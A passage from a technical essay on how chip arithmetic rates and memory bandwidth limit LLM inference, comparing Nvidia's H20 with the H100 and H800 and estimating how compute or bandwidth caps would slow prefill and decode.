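The model's design can therefore decide which chip is better for decode. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese AI company StepFun, estimated which of four chips, including the H800 and the H20, would be cheapest for decoding each of several models. The H20 was cheapest for Qwen3 MoE, an Alibaba model with grouped-query attention, and the H800 was cheapest for DeepSeek-V3. By the paper's figures, attention performs about 32 operations per byte in Qwen3 MoE and 510 in DeepSeek-V3, and the H20's 8-bit ridge point of 74 lies between them. The estimates are theoretical, but they agree with Meng and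 Pan's measurements.

### One user at a time

When a whole model serves a single user, reading the weights affects speed more than attention does, and the H20 does well. Ant engineers tested a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights in *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a report on the blog of LMSYS, a research group that works on inference software. A server with eight 141 GB H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second for one user. The report compares this with 383.7 on the B300, a much newer Nvidia chip.

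In the number formats that the two systems used, the B300 has about 45.6 times the H20's peak arithmetic rate and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth, but it ran only 1.42 times as fast. If arithmetic had been an important limit on the H20, the gap should have been far larger. The comparison is loose because the B300's speed comes from a separate report and the H20's is the highest measured across nine prompt lengths. The H20's speeds ranged from 183 to 271, and even the lowest is nearly half the B300's speed.

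Ant's engineers also used the H20's idle arithmetic capacity for speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Checking several tokens takes more arithmetic than producing one, but it requires reading few additional bytes of weights if the tokens use the same experts. On two servers, one stream ran at 38 or 39 tokens per second without this method and at roughly 150 to 174 with it. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic throughput, but it evidently still has some to spare when serving one user.

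The shortfall from 1.67 to 1.42 suggests that something besides memory bandwidth, possibly communication between chips, takes up part of each pass. For a single stream on 16 H20s, Liu calculates a minimum of 4.9 milliseconds per token with DeepSeek-V3.2, of which reading the weights takes 0.6. Most of the rest is the fixed delay of the 122 exchanges between chips in each pass.

Long prompts are slow to process by comparison. The system processed at most 8,450 prompt tokens per second per server, and a prompt of one million tokens took 43.7 seconds on 32 H20s.

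### Busy servers

The H20 loses its advantage with DeepSeek's models when many requests run together, as they do in commercial services. Zhang and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1, which has the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, on H20s in 2025. For comparison with stronger chips, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives figures for DeepSeek's own service on H800s, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s. The table converts all three sets of results to tokens per second per chip.

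| Deployment | Chip | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | H20 | 2,060 | 714 |
| DeepSeek's own service | H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| LMSYS | H100 | 6,540 | 2,790 |

The H100 was 3.2 times as fast in prefill and 3.9 times as fast in decode. Neither ratio is close to the simple forecast, in which the H100 is 6.7 times as fast in prefill and slightly slower in decode. Part of the difference comes from the tests. Ant used prompts of 4,096 tokens and LMSYS used 2,000, the H100s worked in a much larger group, and Ant had to meet limits on the delay between tokens. For decode, *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* provides a closer comparison. It reports that DeepSeek-V3 produced 2,324 tokens per second per Hopper GPU, presumably an H800, with a 4K context and at most 50 milliseconds per token. Ant's service tier with the same delay limit produced 675 tokens per second per GPU.

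A large enough batch explains the decode result. In Ant's arrangement, 16 chips each keep their own requests' caches and share the experts. For this layout, Liu gives 15.3 milliseconds of memory reads and 3.0 of arithmetic per pass with 64 requests of 8K tokens. Almost all of the memory time is spent reading weights, so it hardly changes as requests are added, while the arithmetic time grows with each one. Extrapolating from these figures, I estimate that arithmetic takes longer than memory reads above about 390 requests, or 24 per chip, and Ant ran up to 48 per chip.

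Its measurements show the H20 reaching its arithmetic limit at about that point. Raising the number of requests per chip from 12 to 32 increased output from 423 to 675 tokens per second, although the settings for speculative decoding also changed. Going from 32 to 48 added only 6%. The effect of speculative decoding also points to this limit. Guessing further ahead raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per chip. With 32 requests, it lowered output from 675 to 554, because the chip no longer had idle capacity to check guesses that turned out to be wrong.

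In prefill, the H20 did better than its specifications suggest because the stronger chips left more of their capacity unused. DeepSeek-R1 performs about 74 billion operations per token with its weights, so Ant's prefill rate on the H20 amounts to roughly 150 TFLOP/s, half of the chip's 8-bit peak. The H100's rate amounts to about 480 TFLOP/s, a quarter of its peak. A chip with very fast arithmetic spends a larger share of its time on communication and other work that faster arithmetic does not speed up. This evidence suggests that a cap that cut the peak rate 6.7-fold would slow real prefill by a smaller factor.

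### The same money spent on each chip

The only published test of the H20 against the H800 on whole tasks used groups of chips that cost about the same. Gao and colleagues put the cost of an H800 at 2.85 times that of an H20, so they compared six H20s with two H800s. Both groups ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on tasks from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

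In the game FrozenLake, the model takes many short turns and reprocesses a growing history, so prefill dominates. The two H800s finished in as little as 53% of the time the H20s took. In a set of mathematics problems, the model writes long chains of reasoning over a few turns, so decode dominates, and the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s, depending on the batch size.

Gao and colleagues attribute the second result to the H20's higher memory bandwidth. But each H20 has only 19% more bandwidth, and the H20 group had three times as many chips. When each group's speed is divided by its number of chips, one H20 runs at 42% to 68% of an H800's speed on the decode-heavy task and about 18% on the prefill-heavy one. The prefill-heavy figure is close to the 15% predicted from the chips' arithmetic rates. The decode-heavy figure is well below the lead predicted from bandwidth, perhaps because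 the task includes some prefill and large batches. Dividing by the number of chips also probably understates the H20's speed, since a round of such training ends when its slowest sequence does, and additional chips do little to speed up a single sequence. The H20 group's advantage on mathematics therefore comes mainly from the chip's lower price.

### Other differences between the chips

An ideal experiment would change only the arithmetic rate. The H20 also has higher memory bandwidth than the H100. Calculation can correct for that difference, but several others are harder to remove.

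Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, reports from a benchmark listing that the H20 has 78 active cores, compared with 132 in the fastest H100. The missing cores account for only part of the reduction in arithmetic. Each H20 core performs about 1.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second and each H100 core about 7.5 trillion, so Nvidia must also have cut the rate per core to about a quarter. The cut seems to fall mostly on the matrix units that language models use. In Geekbench's general test of GPU computing, which probably makes little use of those units, the H20 scored only 29% below the 132-core H100. A throttle that slowed every operation on an H100 equally would slow other software more than the H20's design does. However, the H20 also lacks the shared memory that belonged to the missing cores, which a throttle on arithmetic would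 leave in place.

The H20 has 96 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB. A model whose weights occupy 70 GB therefore leaves at most 26 GB for the KV cache on an H20 and 10 GB on an H100, so the H20 can hold more than twice as many sequences. Some of the H20's throughput in such a case would come from the larger batch. The effect is larger for the 141 GB version of the H20. Ant's engineers chose that version for decode and used 96 GB chips for prefill, which does not have to keep each request's cache for long.

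Software may matter more than any of these factors. On the same H20s, with 4K prompts and 32 requests per chip, successive software improvements for DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised decode throughput from 320 to 703 tokens per second per chip. That 2.2-fold gain is nearly as large as the 2.6-fold difference between Ant's H20s and DeepSeek's H800s in 2025. Comparisons between different teams' systems therefore cannot measure the hardware's effect precisely. Meng and Pan's measurements are better evidence because both chips ran the same programs, though one of those programs suited the H800 better.

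### Why Chinese companies bought it

The H20 sold in large numbers. Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia produced more than one million in 2024, most of them probably for China. Mujtaba reports a price of about $12,000 per H20 and expected revenue of up to $12 billion from Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. At that price, $12 billion would also correspond to about a million H20s if they made up all the sales.

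These sales are weak evidence of how buyers would have chosen between an H20 and an H100. The United States had already barred exports of the H100 to China, and it extended the ban to the H800 in October 2023. Chinese firms could buy the H20 legally until Washington required a license for it too. Their other options were domestic chips and older chips already in the country. According to Mujtaba, Huawei could not fill all its orders, and the H20 offered better performance and software than competing Chinese chips. Zhang and colleagues at Ant similarly cite the H20's wide availability and low cost, and they describe its low arithmetic throughput as a problem their software had to work around.

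Alibaba's case is more informative about technical merit because the company had both chips. Gao and colleagues built their system to send training and prompt-heavy tasks to H800s and decode-heavy tasks to H20s. This was sensible at the prices they used, and a buyer free to import any chip might have done the same. But the ban may have raised the price of the H800, and at equal prices the case for the H20 would be much weaker.

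The timing of demand also suggests that companies bought the H20 because it was available. Somala reports that ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies ordered many more H20s after DeepSeek released its models. Those models use latent attention, for which the H20 is poorly suited when a server is busy. The firms needed more capacity to serve DeepSeek's models, and the H20 was the Nvidia chip they could get.

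## Measuring a running chip

The H20 and the H100 differ in more than their arithmetic rates, so a test on a single chip better isolates the effect of arithmetic speed. A GPU's cores and memory have separate clocks, so an administrator can lower the core clock while the memory runs at its rated speed, then time prefill and decode separately. Halving the core clock should double the duration of a phase limited by arithmetic, but hardly change the duration of one limited by memory bandwidth. Researchers have run this test mainly to find ways to save electricity, not to enforce a limit, but the measurements also indicate how each phase would respond to slower arithmetic.

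Lowering the core clock slows arithmetic, but it also slows the cores' requests for data from memory and, on Nvidia's GPUs, the caches. If decode runs just as fast at half the core clock, halving the arithmetic rate alone would not slow it either. If decode does slow down, the cause could be the arithmetic, the caches or the memory requests.

### From 2,842 MHz down to 180

Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic (2025), in *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling*, ran five models with 1 to 32 billion weights on an RTX PRO 6000, an Nvidia workstation GPU, at core clocks of 180, 487, 960, 1,500, 2,000, 2,505 and 2,842 MHz. They left the memory clock at its default. They report that decode speed was the same at all seven clocks, while prefill slowed increasingly below about 1,000 MHz. The table shows how much each phase's duration changed between the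 highest clock and the lowest.

| Model | Prefill, 1 sequence | Prefill, 8 sequences | Decode, 1 sequence | Decode, 8 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | +52.4% | +21.7% | +0.7% | −0.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +37.4% | +8.5% | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | +23.3% | +3.4% | +0.1% | −0.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | +11.2% | +1.4% | −0.2% | −0.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | +4.4% | +0.5% | −0.2% | −0.3% |

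The prefill figures make the whole experiment hard to trust, including the decode figures that look like strong support for the memory limit. If arithmetic limits prefill, a clock almost 16 times slower should make prefill take almost 16 times as long, but the largest increase was 52%. Larger models and batches slowed the least, although they involve more arithmetic and should have slowed the most. A fixed delay added to each request would produce that pattern.

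It is just as odd that, with one sequence, the largest model finished its requests in 36.5% less time at 960 MHz than at 2,842 MHz. The GPU may not have held the requested clock speeds during the runs. If so, the decode figures are weak evidence about decoding at 180 MHz. Anyone repeating the test should record the actual clock speed throughout each run.

### Where decode begins to slow

*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* gives a more credible answer for the H200. Its tests covered five models of about 4 billion weights each, at five core clocks from 390 to 1,980 MHz. With outputs of 1,000 tokens, lowering the clock to 780 MHz reduced throughput by about 1% or less at every batch size up to 32, except in one case, where it fell by 4%. With a single sequence at 390 MHz, even then models with grouped-query attention slowed down, but models with latent attention, or with designs that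 replace most of the attention layers, kept their speed.

Arithmetic cannot explain the slowdown at 390 MHz. The H200 has a ridge point of 206 at full clock, so its cores could slow to about 10 MHz before the arithmetic for one sequence took longer than reading memory. The matrix units process tokens in groups of eight and pad the group when there is only one, but this wasted work raises the threshold to only about 77 MHz.

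More likely, the cores could no longer fetch data fast enough. Suppose each of 132 cores can take in 64 bytes per clock cycle. At 1,980 MHz they could take in 16.7 TB/s, far more than the 4.8 TB/s that the H200's memory supplies. At 780 MHz they could take in 6.6 TB/s, but at 390 MHz only 3.3 TB/s, so some of the memory bandwidth would go unused. A slower clock also lengthens each request's trip through the caches, and a core can have only a limited number of requests outstanding.

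The software hid part of the effect of lowering the clock. The tests used vLLM, a common program for running language models, in a mode in which the CPU launches every kernel separately. A kernel is a small GPU program that performs one step of the calculation, such as a matrix multiplication. At the default clock, the GPU was running a kernel less than half the time and spent the rest waiting for the next launch. At lower clocks the kernels took longer, but at first the extra time only filled these gaps. By the time throughput fell, the kernels must have been taking more than twice as long as at the default clock. With software that leaves no gaps, throughput would probably start to fall at a higher clock speed.

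Large batches with long outputs were more sensitive to lower clock speeds. With 16,000 output tokens and at least 16 sequences, the models with grouped-query attention needed 1,590 MHz to stay within 5% of full throughput. Attention over a large KV cache keeps the GPU busy for longer, which leaves fewer idle gaps to absorb a slowdown, and the cores must issue many more requests for data. The roofline bound does not predict this sensitivity, since a larger cache makes decode depend even more on memory.

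A power limit cannot replace a clock setting in this test. Decoding one sequence with 1,000 output tokens drew only 150 to 215 W on a chip rated at 700 W, so even a 280 W limit had almost no effect. With large batches and long outputs, the same limit cut throughput by up to 44%.

In *GreenLLM*, Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025) ran a similar sweep to tune a system of the same name, which saves energy by lowering the core clock whenever a service can still meet its response-time targets. They ran Qwen3-14B with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's optimized inference software, on A100s, the data-center GPUs that preceded the H100. They varied the core clock from 210 to 1,410 MHz and kept the memory clock fixed. The prefill test used prompts of 256 to 1,024 tokens and stopped after one output token. The decode test used 32-token prompts and outputs of 256 to 1,024 tokens.

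The time per decoded token leveled off at high clock speeds, while prefill kept getting faster. Liu and colleagues plot energy rather than delay against clock speed, so their curves don't show exactly where decode begins to slow. Decode used the least energy somewhat below 1,200 MHz. Above that, power rose proportionally more than speed, so decode used more energy.

GreenLLM's results show that decode does slow at low clocks. At a light load of 200 to 400 tokens per second, the 90th-percentile time between tokens was about 60 to 66 milliseconds with GreenLLM and 40 to 46 with Nvidia's default clock control. In a separate run at light load, GreenLLM lowered the clock to about 450 MHz, while the default control kept it between 1,100 and 1,400. If the clocks were similar in both runs, cutting the clock by roughly two thirds lengthened the time per token by a little under half, whereas the same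 cut would have roughly tripled the time for an arithmetic-limited phase.

Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, found a similar threshold in a simulated accelerator, where decode stopped getting faster between 400 and 600 MHz but prefill kept improving. Going by the credible evidence, small-batch decode tolerates a core clock at about half its maximum, but not necessarily a 16-fold cut.

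### Reading the hardware counters

A clock test shows whether the speed of the cores matters, but not what else might be the limit. Changing the core clock has little effect on decode speed when memory bandwidth is the limit, but also when the GPU is mostly waiting for the CPU to launch kernels. Hardware counters, which record how busy each part of the chip is, can distinguish the two cases. High memory traffic with little arithmetic indicates a bandwidth limit. If both are low, the chip is waiting for something else.

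In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) read the performance counters on an H100 while vLLM ran Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. During decode, the matrix units were active less than 30% of the time on average, and the cores issued instructions at less than 10% of their maximum rate. Memory reads averaged close to 80% of the available bandwidth, with peaks near 100%. At batch 256, bandwidth was nearly saturated and adding sequences no longer raised throughput much.

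Most of the pressure came from attention. The next table gives the readings for the attention kernel at the end of a 256-token output.

| Sequences | Prompt length | Operations per byte | Arithmetic performed | Memory bandwidth used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 3.95 | 1.8 TFLOP/s | 28% |
| 34 | 256 | 3.87 | 4.3 TFLOP/s | 68% |
| 258 | 256 | 3.96 | 5.9 TFLOP/s | 92% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 3.97 | 5.6 TFLOP/s | 87% |

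Attention's arithmetic intensity stays near four operations per byte, as Singh's formula predicts. More sequences or longer prompts increase arithmetic and memory traffic in the same proportion, so attention moves toward the bandwidth limit but never comes near the arithmetic limit. The L2 cache did little to reduce memory traffic, because it held the requested data at most 7% of the time.

These H100s were an unusual version with 1.62 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about half the standard figure. Their ridge point is 610 operations per byte instead of 295, so they reach the memory limit sooner than an ordinary H100 does. Although average activity is below 30%, the matrix units are much busier during the feed-forward multiplications, so cutting the chip's arithmetic rate by 70% would make those multiplications take longer.

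Reading the counters can distort the result. Nsight Compute, Nvidia's tool for this purpose, fixes the core clock at a reduced speed unless the user turns that setting off. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), a study of numerical simulation code, found that the default setting held a GB200, a recent Nvidia chip, at 1.09 GHz instead of 2.06 GHz. Each of 35 kernels reached a lower share of attainable performance at the normal clock speed, by up to 47%, and no simple rule converted the percentages at one clock speed into those at the other.

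*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* reports a similar problem with PyTorch's profiler, which increased the time per token from 17.0 to 54.4 milliseconds on an H100 but hardly changed it on an L4. Speed measurements therefore need a separate run with the profiler off. The cloud provider in that study also blocked Nsight Compute, which needs access to the host machine's driver. An outside inspector would have the same difficulty on a rented GPU unless the provider cooperated.

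### Why an H100 used 27% of its bandwidth

The same study shows the main weakness of inferring speed from bandwidth. It covered three models on four Nvidia GPUs, running one sequence at a time, at four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory, leaving 44 cases. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B with 16-bit weights and a context of 2,048 tokens. The minimum time is calculated using the chip's rated bandwidth.

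| GPU | Memory bandwidth | Minimum time per token | Measured time per token | Minimum as a share of measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 GB/s | 51.2 ms | 63.2 ms | 81% |
| L40S | 864 GB/s | 17.8 ms | 24.6 ms | 72% |
| A100 (80 GB) | 2,039 GB/s | 7.5 ms | 24.2 ms | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 4.6 ms | 17.0 ms | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the L4's memory bandwidth but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 was barely faster than the L40S, despite having more than twice its bandwidth.

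Part of the explanation is launch overhead, the time the CPU spends preparing and launching kernels. Each of the model's 28 layers needs about ten kernels, so every token requires roughly 280 launches. On an L4, most kernels run long enough for the CPU to prepare the next one. An H100 finishes them much sooner and is then idle until the CPU launches the next one.

To test this explanation, the study used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of kernels once and then replays it with a single command, leaving the kernels unchanged. Under criteria set in advance, a speedup below about 1.15-fold on the H100, or above that on the L4, would count against the explanation. Over ten sessions, the H100's average time per token fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, a 1.26-fold speedup, while the L4 gained only 1.03-fold. The H100's speedup shrank to 1.11-fold with four sequences and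 to 1.04-fold at the longest context, because the GPU spends less time waiting when kernels run longer.

Launch overhead therefore explains only part of the gap. The study calls it the binding constraint on the H100 at short contexts, but removing it closed about 30% of the gap to the minimum. At 11.8 milliseconds, the H100 was still at 39% of its memory bound.

The study also ran the models directly in PyTorch, a general-purpose machine-learning library, without an optimized inference program. The results at long context suggest that this slowed inference. When the context of Llama-3.1-8B grew from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the H100 took 10 milliseconds longer per token, although reading the additional cache should take only about 0.6 milliseconds. Extra copying of the cache by the software is a more plausible cause than any property of the chip.

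Optimized programs come closer to the bound. *MegaOps* (2026), which describes a system that overlaps successive kernels, reports that vLLM already used a high share of the achievable bandwidth on A100 and L40 GPUs when the model was large. The paper's system ran on average 1.23 times as fast as vLLM on the A100 and 1.15 times as fast on the L40. On the H100, with prompts and outputs of 1,024 tokens, it was 1.19 times as fast on average and 1.40 times as fast at most. In the 1.40 case, vLLM reached at most about 71% of the bound, since the faster system could not exceed the bound.

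*AutoMegaKernel* (2026) fuses the whole pass into a single kernel, which removes the launches between steps. With 8-bit weights, it was up to 1.33 times as fast on an L4 as Nvidia's standard 16-bit routines with CUDA Graphs, well short of the twofold gain expected from reading half as many bytes. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) compares its fused kernels with vLLM and SGLang, another widely used inference program, and enables CUDA Graphs in both. The H100's 27% is therefore a poor guide to what a competent operator would achieve.

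Recasens and colleagues measured high bandwidth use, but 80 percent of 1.62 TB/s is 1.3 TB/s, about the rate at which the H100 in the four-GPU study read memory with CUDA Graphs enabled. Their measurement therefore does not show how close a standard H100 can come to its peak bandwidth.

### How much a bandwidth cap would then slow the chip

If a chip uses only 27% of its memory bandwidth, a moderate cap on bandwidth may not slow it. If a regulator halved the H100's bandwidth to 1,675 GB/s, the minimum time per token for Qwen-2.5-7B would double from 4.6 to 9.2 milliseconds, which is still well below the 17.0 milliseconds the basic software took.

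The effect depends on how much the memory reads overlap with the other delays. If they overlap fully, the slower reads fit into time the chip previously wasted, much as slower kernels filled the launch gaps in the H200 tests. If they do not overlap at all, each token takes up to 4.6 milliseconds longer. The table gives both extremes, and its last row assumes software that reaches 80% of the unthrottled chip's bound.

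| Software on the H100 | Time per token at full bandwidth | Time per token at half bandwidth | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic PyTorch | 17.0 ms | 17.0 to 21.6 ms | 0 to 27% |
| PyTorch with CUDA Graphs | 11.8 ms | 11.8 to 16.4 ms | 0 to 39% |
| Software at 80% of the bound | 5.7 ms | 9.2 to 10.3 ms | 60 to 80% |

The same cap on an L4 would raise the minimum to 102 milliseconds and slow even the basic software by at least 62%, because that chip already uses most of its bandwidth.

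A regulator who tested the cap on an H100 running basic software might conclude that it had no effect, even though efficient software would lose more than a third of its speed. An operator running basic software could also respond to the cap by improving the software. At half bandwidth, the efficient software in the last row would still produce a token every 9.2 to 10.3 milliseconds, faster than the basic software ran before the cap.

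A bandwidth cap is certain to slow a system only if it is lower than the average rate at which the system already reads memory. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the H100, that rate was about 900 GB/s with the basic software and 1,300 GB/s with CUDA Graphs. Both are far below the 3,350 GB/s on the data sheet, so a regulator has to measure the rate with the fastest software available instead of taking a fraction of the rated bandwidth.

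## When arithmetic is the limit

Most of the decode measurements so far come from small batches and conventional attention, where arithmetic matters least. Commercial services often read very long prompts, process hundreds of requests in each batch and use idle arithmetic capacity for extra work. A FLOP/s cap would slow much of this. Unless otherwise noted, the cap is again a 6.7-fold cut in an H100's arithmetic rate, with its memory bandwidth unchanged.

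### How much of the work is prefill

Coding agents depend heavily on prefill. At each step, the model reads the text so far and writes a short command, such as a file edit or a test run. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text for the next step. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that the total input grows with the square of the number of steps, because every step sends the whole history again.

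*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 357,161 such steps from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. The models received 54.9 billion input tokens and wrote 187 million output tokens, a ratio of 294 to 1. If the chips had processed all of that input from scratch, prefill would have accounted for nearly all the arithmetic.

Services avoid most of this work through prefix caching, which keeps the KV cache from one step to the next. The chip loads the stored keys and values for the old text and runs prefill only on the new text. In the trace, stored caches covered 95.7% of the input and left 2.34 billion tokens for prefill, or 12.5 for each output token. A token needs about the same arithmetic with the weights in prefill as in decoding, so prefill accounted for about 93% of that arithmetic even with caching.

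Its share of the time is much smaller for a single user. In the median step, the service had about 119,000 tokens in the cache, processed 875 new ones and generated 214. The table applies these numbers to Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 with one user, at the chip's rated speeds. The models in the trace are probably much larger, so the proportions matter more than the times.

| Earlier text | Prefill before the cut | Prefill after the cut | Decode | Whole step before | Whole step after |
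|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the cache | 0.07 s | 0.47 s | 2.02 s | 2.09 s | 2.49 s |
| Not in the cache | 5.76 s | 38.5 s | 2.02 s | 7.78 s | 40.5 s |

The cut makes the step 19% longer with a stored cache and 5.2 times as long without one. In both cases the agent's whole task slows less than the step does, because tool calls such as test runs took about 60% of the response time in the trace.

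Caching does not remove all the work of processing old text. New tokens still have to attend to the old ones, which takes about four fifths of the prefill arithmetic in the first row. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) may therefore overstate the saving. It uses figures from GitHub Copilot's coding agent, with a median context of 68,000 tokens, of which 63,000 are cached. It estimates that caching cuts prefill energy 13.6-fold, which is the ratio of 68,000 tokens to the 5,000 new ones. The energy for reading the KV cache during decode stays about 13 times as high as in the paper's non-agentic comparison, because decode has to read the whole cache whether the service computed it afresh or reused it.

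Cache misses happen mostly after a user pauses, because a service discards the cache of a user who has been idle too long. The share of input found in the cache was 84.4% in steps that began with a message from the developer, compared with 97.5% in steps that began with a tool's result. According to Zhu and colleagues, such misses caused several times as much prefill as new text did. An operator could avoid perhaps three quarters of the remaining prefill by storing caches for longer. This would be an obvious response to an arithmetic cap, and it requires storage, which the cap does not restrict.

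For an operator running many agents, chip time matters more than the length of one step. If a workload has 12.5 tokens of prefill per token of output, prefill would take 84% of its chip time at the prefill and decode speeds in LMSYS's H100 test. The same work would need 3.3 times as many chips at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured on H20s.

Both sets of rates come from short prompts, and long contexts slow decode. With contexts of one million tokens, LMSYS reports about 750 prefill tokens and 177 decode tokens per second per H20 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At those speeds, prefill would still take about three quarters of the chip time. This estimate is rough because it combines one service's token counts with another's speeds, but it suggests that an arithmetic cap would raise the cost of running many agents far more than it would delay one agent whose cache is intact.

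### Separate chips for prefill and decode

When prefill and decode share a chip, one user's long prefill can delay everyone else's replies. Many operators therefore run prefill on one server and decode on another, and send the finished KV cache from the first to the second (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Sharing a chip is less of a problem for agents, because prefix caching leaves little to prefill at most steps. *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found that with 262,144 tokens in active caches, decode determined how long a combined pass took.

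With separate servers, a FLOP/s cap mainly slows the prefill group, so the number of extra servers needed depends on that group's share of the total. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, report that DeepSeek provided ten times as many servers for decode as for prefill when it deployed DeepSeek-V3. If the cap slowed prefill 6.7-fold and did not affect decode, a service with that ratio would need about 50% more servers to handle the same traffic. Ant runs two prefill servers for every two-server decode group. With equal groups like these, the same slowdown would require almost four times as many servers.

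Extra servers restore throughput, but they shorten the wait for the first token only if several of them can work on one prompt. LMSYS compared groups of 16 and 32 H20 chips in which each server holds some of the model's layers and passes the prompt along in chunks. For a prompt of one million tokens, the larger group cut the wait by 45%, close to the ideal of 50%. For prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, it was either no faster or clearly slower, because a short prompt has too few chunks to keep every server busy.

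### Large batches and mixture-of-experts models

For a dense model with 16-bit weights, arithmetic can become the limit on decode on the capped H100 at a batch size between 44 and 169 sequences, depending on how well the software overlaps its work. A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch to reach that point, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so on average an expert receives 1/32 of the batch.

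With 8-bit weights, each token that reaches an expert adds two operations per byte of weights read. An H100's 8-bit ridge point is 590 operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit at 295 tokens per expert, or about 9,400 tokens per pass across all the chips that share the experts. On the capped chips, which have 6.7 times less arithmetic throughput, it becomes the limit at about 1,400 tokens per pass. A pass with 4,000 tokens would leave arithmetic capacity idle on the full-speed chips, but its expert multiplications would take 2.8 times as long on the capped chips as on the full-speed ones.

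For Ant's groups of 16 H20s, the calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per pass. That is close to the load at which their output leveled off, although attention's arithmetic probably contributed to the leveling.

Services on faster chips can also reach their threshold by pooling more chips. Spreading 9,400 tokens over 96 H100s leaves only 98 per chip. But many services prefer smaller batches to give each user higher speed. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* compared two Nvidia chips on an open mixture-of-experts model, at 80 tokens per second per user. In 8-bit arithmetic, the newer B200 led by a factor of 1.22, which matched its price-adjusted advantage in memory bandwidth. Most of its additional arithmetic capacity went unused. Switching the B200 to 4-bit numbers improved its performance by a further factor of 2.4 to 3.1. Reading half as many bytes explains at most a factor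 of two, so faster arithmetic or larger batches probably also contributed.

Sparsity has also been moving prefill from the arithmetic limit toward the memory limit, according to *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of memory for AI chips. In DeepSeek-V3, a single 2,048-token prompt gives each expert about 64 tokens, or 128 operations per byte. Memory limits an uncapped H100 at that intensity, so the cut would slow the expert multiplications by only 45%. An agent's 875 new tokens, processed alone, come to 55 operations per byte, and memory would still limit the expert multiplications after the cut. Operators can raise the intensity by combining several users' prompts, which makes better use of fast chips but also makes the work more sensitive to a cap.

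Li and colleagues also found that the number of operations per generated token has held steady or fallen since GPT-3, even though models have grown much larger. If this continues, a fixed FLOP/s cap will restrict decode less with each generation of models.

### Latent attention

Memory bandwidth usually limits attention during decode, but DeepSeek's latent attention is an exception. For each earlier token, it stores one list of 576 numbers, which takes 1,152 bytes at 16 bits per number. All 128 heads use the same list. Each head multiplies its query by all 576 numbers to decide how relevant the token is, then uses 512 of them again to compute its output. This takes 2,176 operations per head and 278,528 for all 128, or about 242 per byte read.

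*AMLA* (2025) lists the arithmetic intensity of several forms of attention.

| Form of attention | Heads that share each stored entry | New tokens per pass | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head (the original form) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grouped-query | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Latent, 64 heads | 64 | 1 | about 121 |
| Latent, 128 heads | 128 | 1 | about 242 |
| Latent, 128 heads | 128 | 2 | about 484 |

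DeepSeek's *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel* (2025) describes decode attention on the H800 as limited by arithmetic. Under this load, the chip lowered its clock to about 1,600 MHz, which reduced its peak from 990 to about 865 TFLOP/s and its ridge point to 258 operations per byte. DeepSeek rounds the intensity of 128 heads up to 256, nearly equal to the ridge point. The program reached 660 TFLOP/s, about three quarters of the reduced peak. At the unrounded intensity of 242 operations per byte, that rate also requires about 2.7 TB/s of memory reads, or four fifths of the chip's bandwidth. The workload is therefore close to both limits, and a large cut to either arithmetic throughput or bandwidth would slow it almost in proportion. This is consistent with Meng and Pan's measurement that the H20 ran this form of attention 5.5 times slower than the H800.

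*Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) similarly found in simulations that the method can move attention toward the arithmetic limit on a range of hardware.

Arithmetic intensity falls when the operator divides the heads among chips. With 16 heads per chip, it is 30 operations per byte, below the H20's ridge point of 37. The program in *FlashMLA-ETAP* reached 89 TFLOP/s on an H20 with this split. The paper attributes the plateau in its results to a probable arithmetic limit, but memory bandwidth is at least as likely an explanation. At 30 operations per byte, the H20's memory could supply data for at most 121 TFLOP/s, which is closer to the measured rate than the arithmetic peak of 148.

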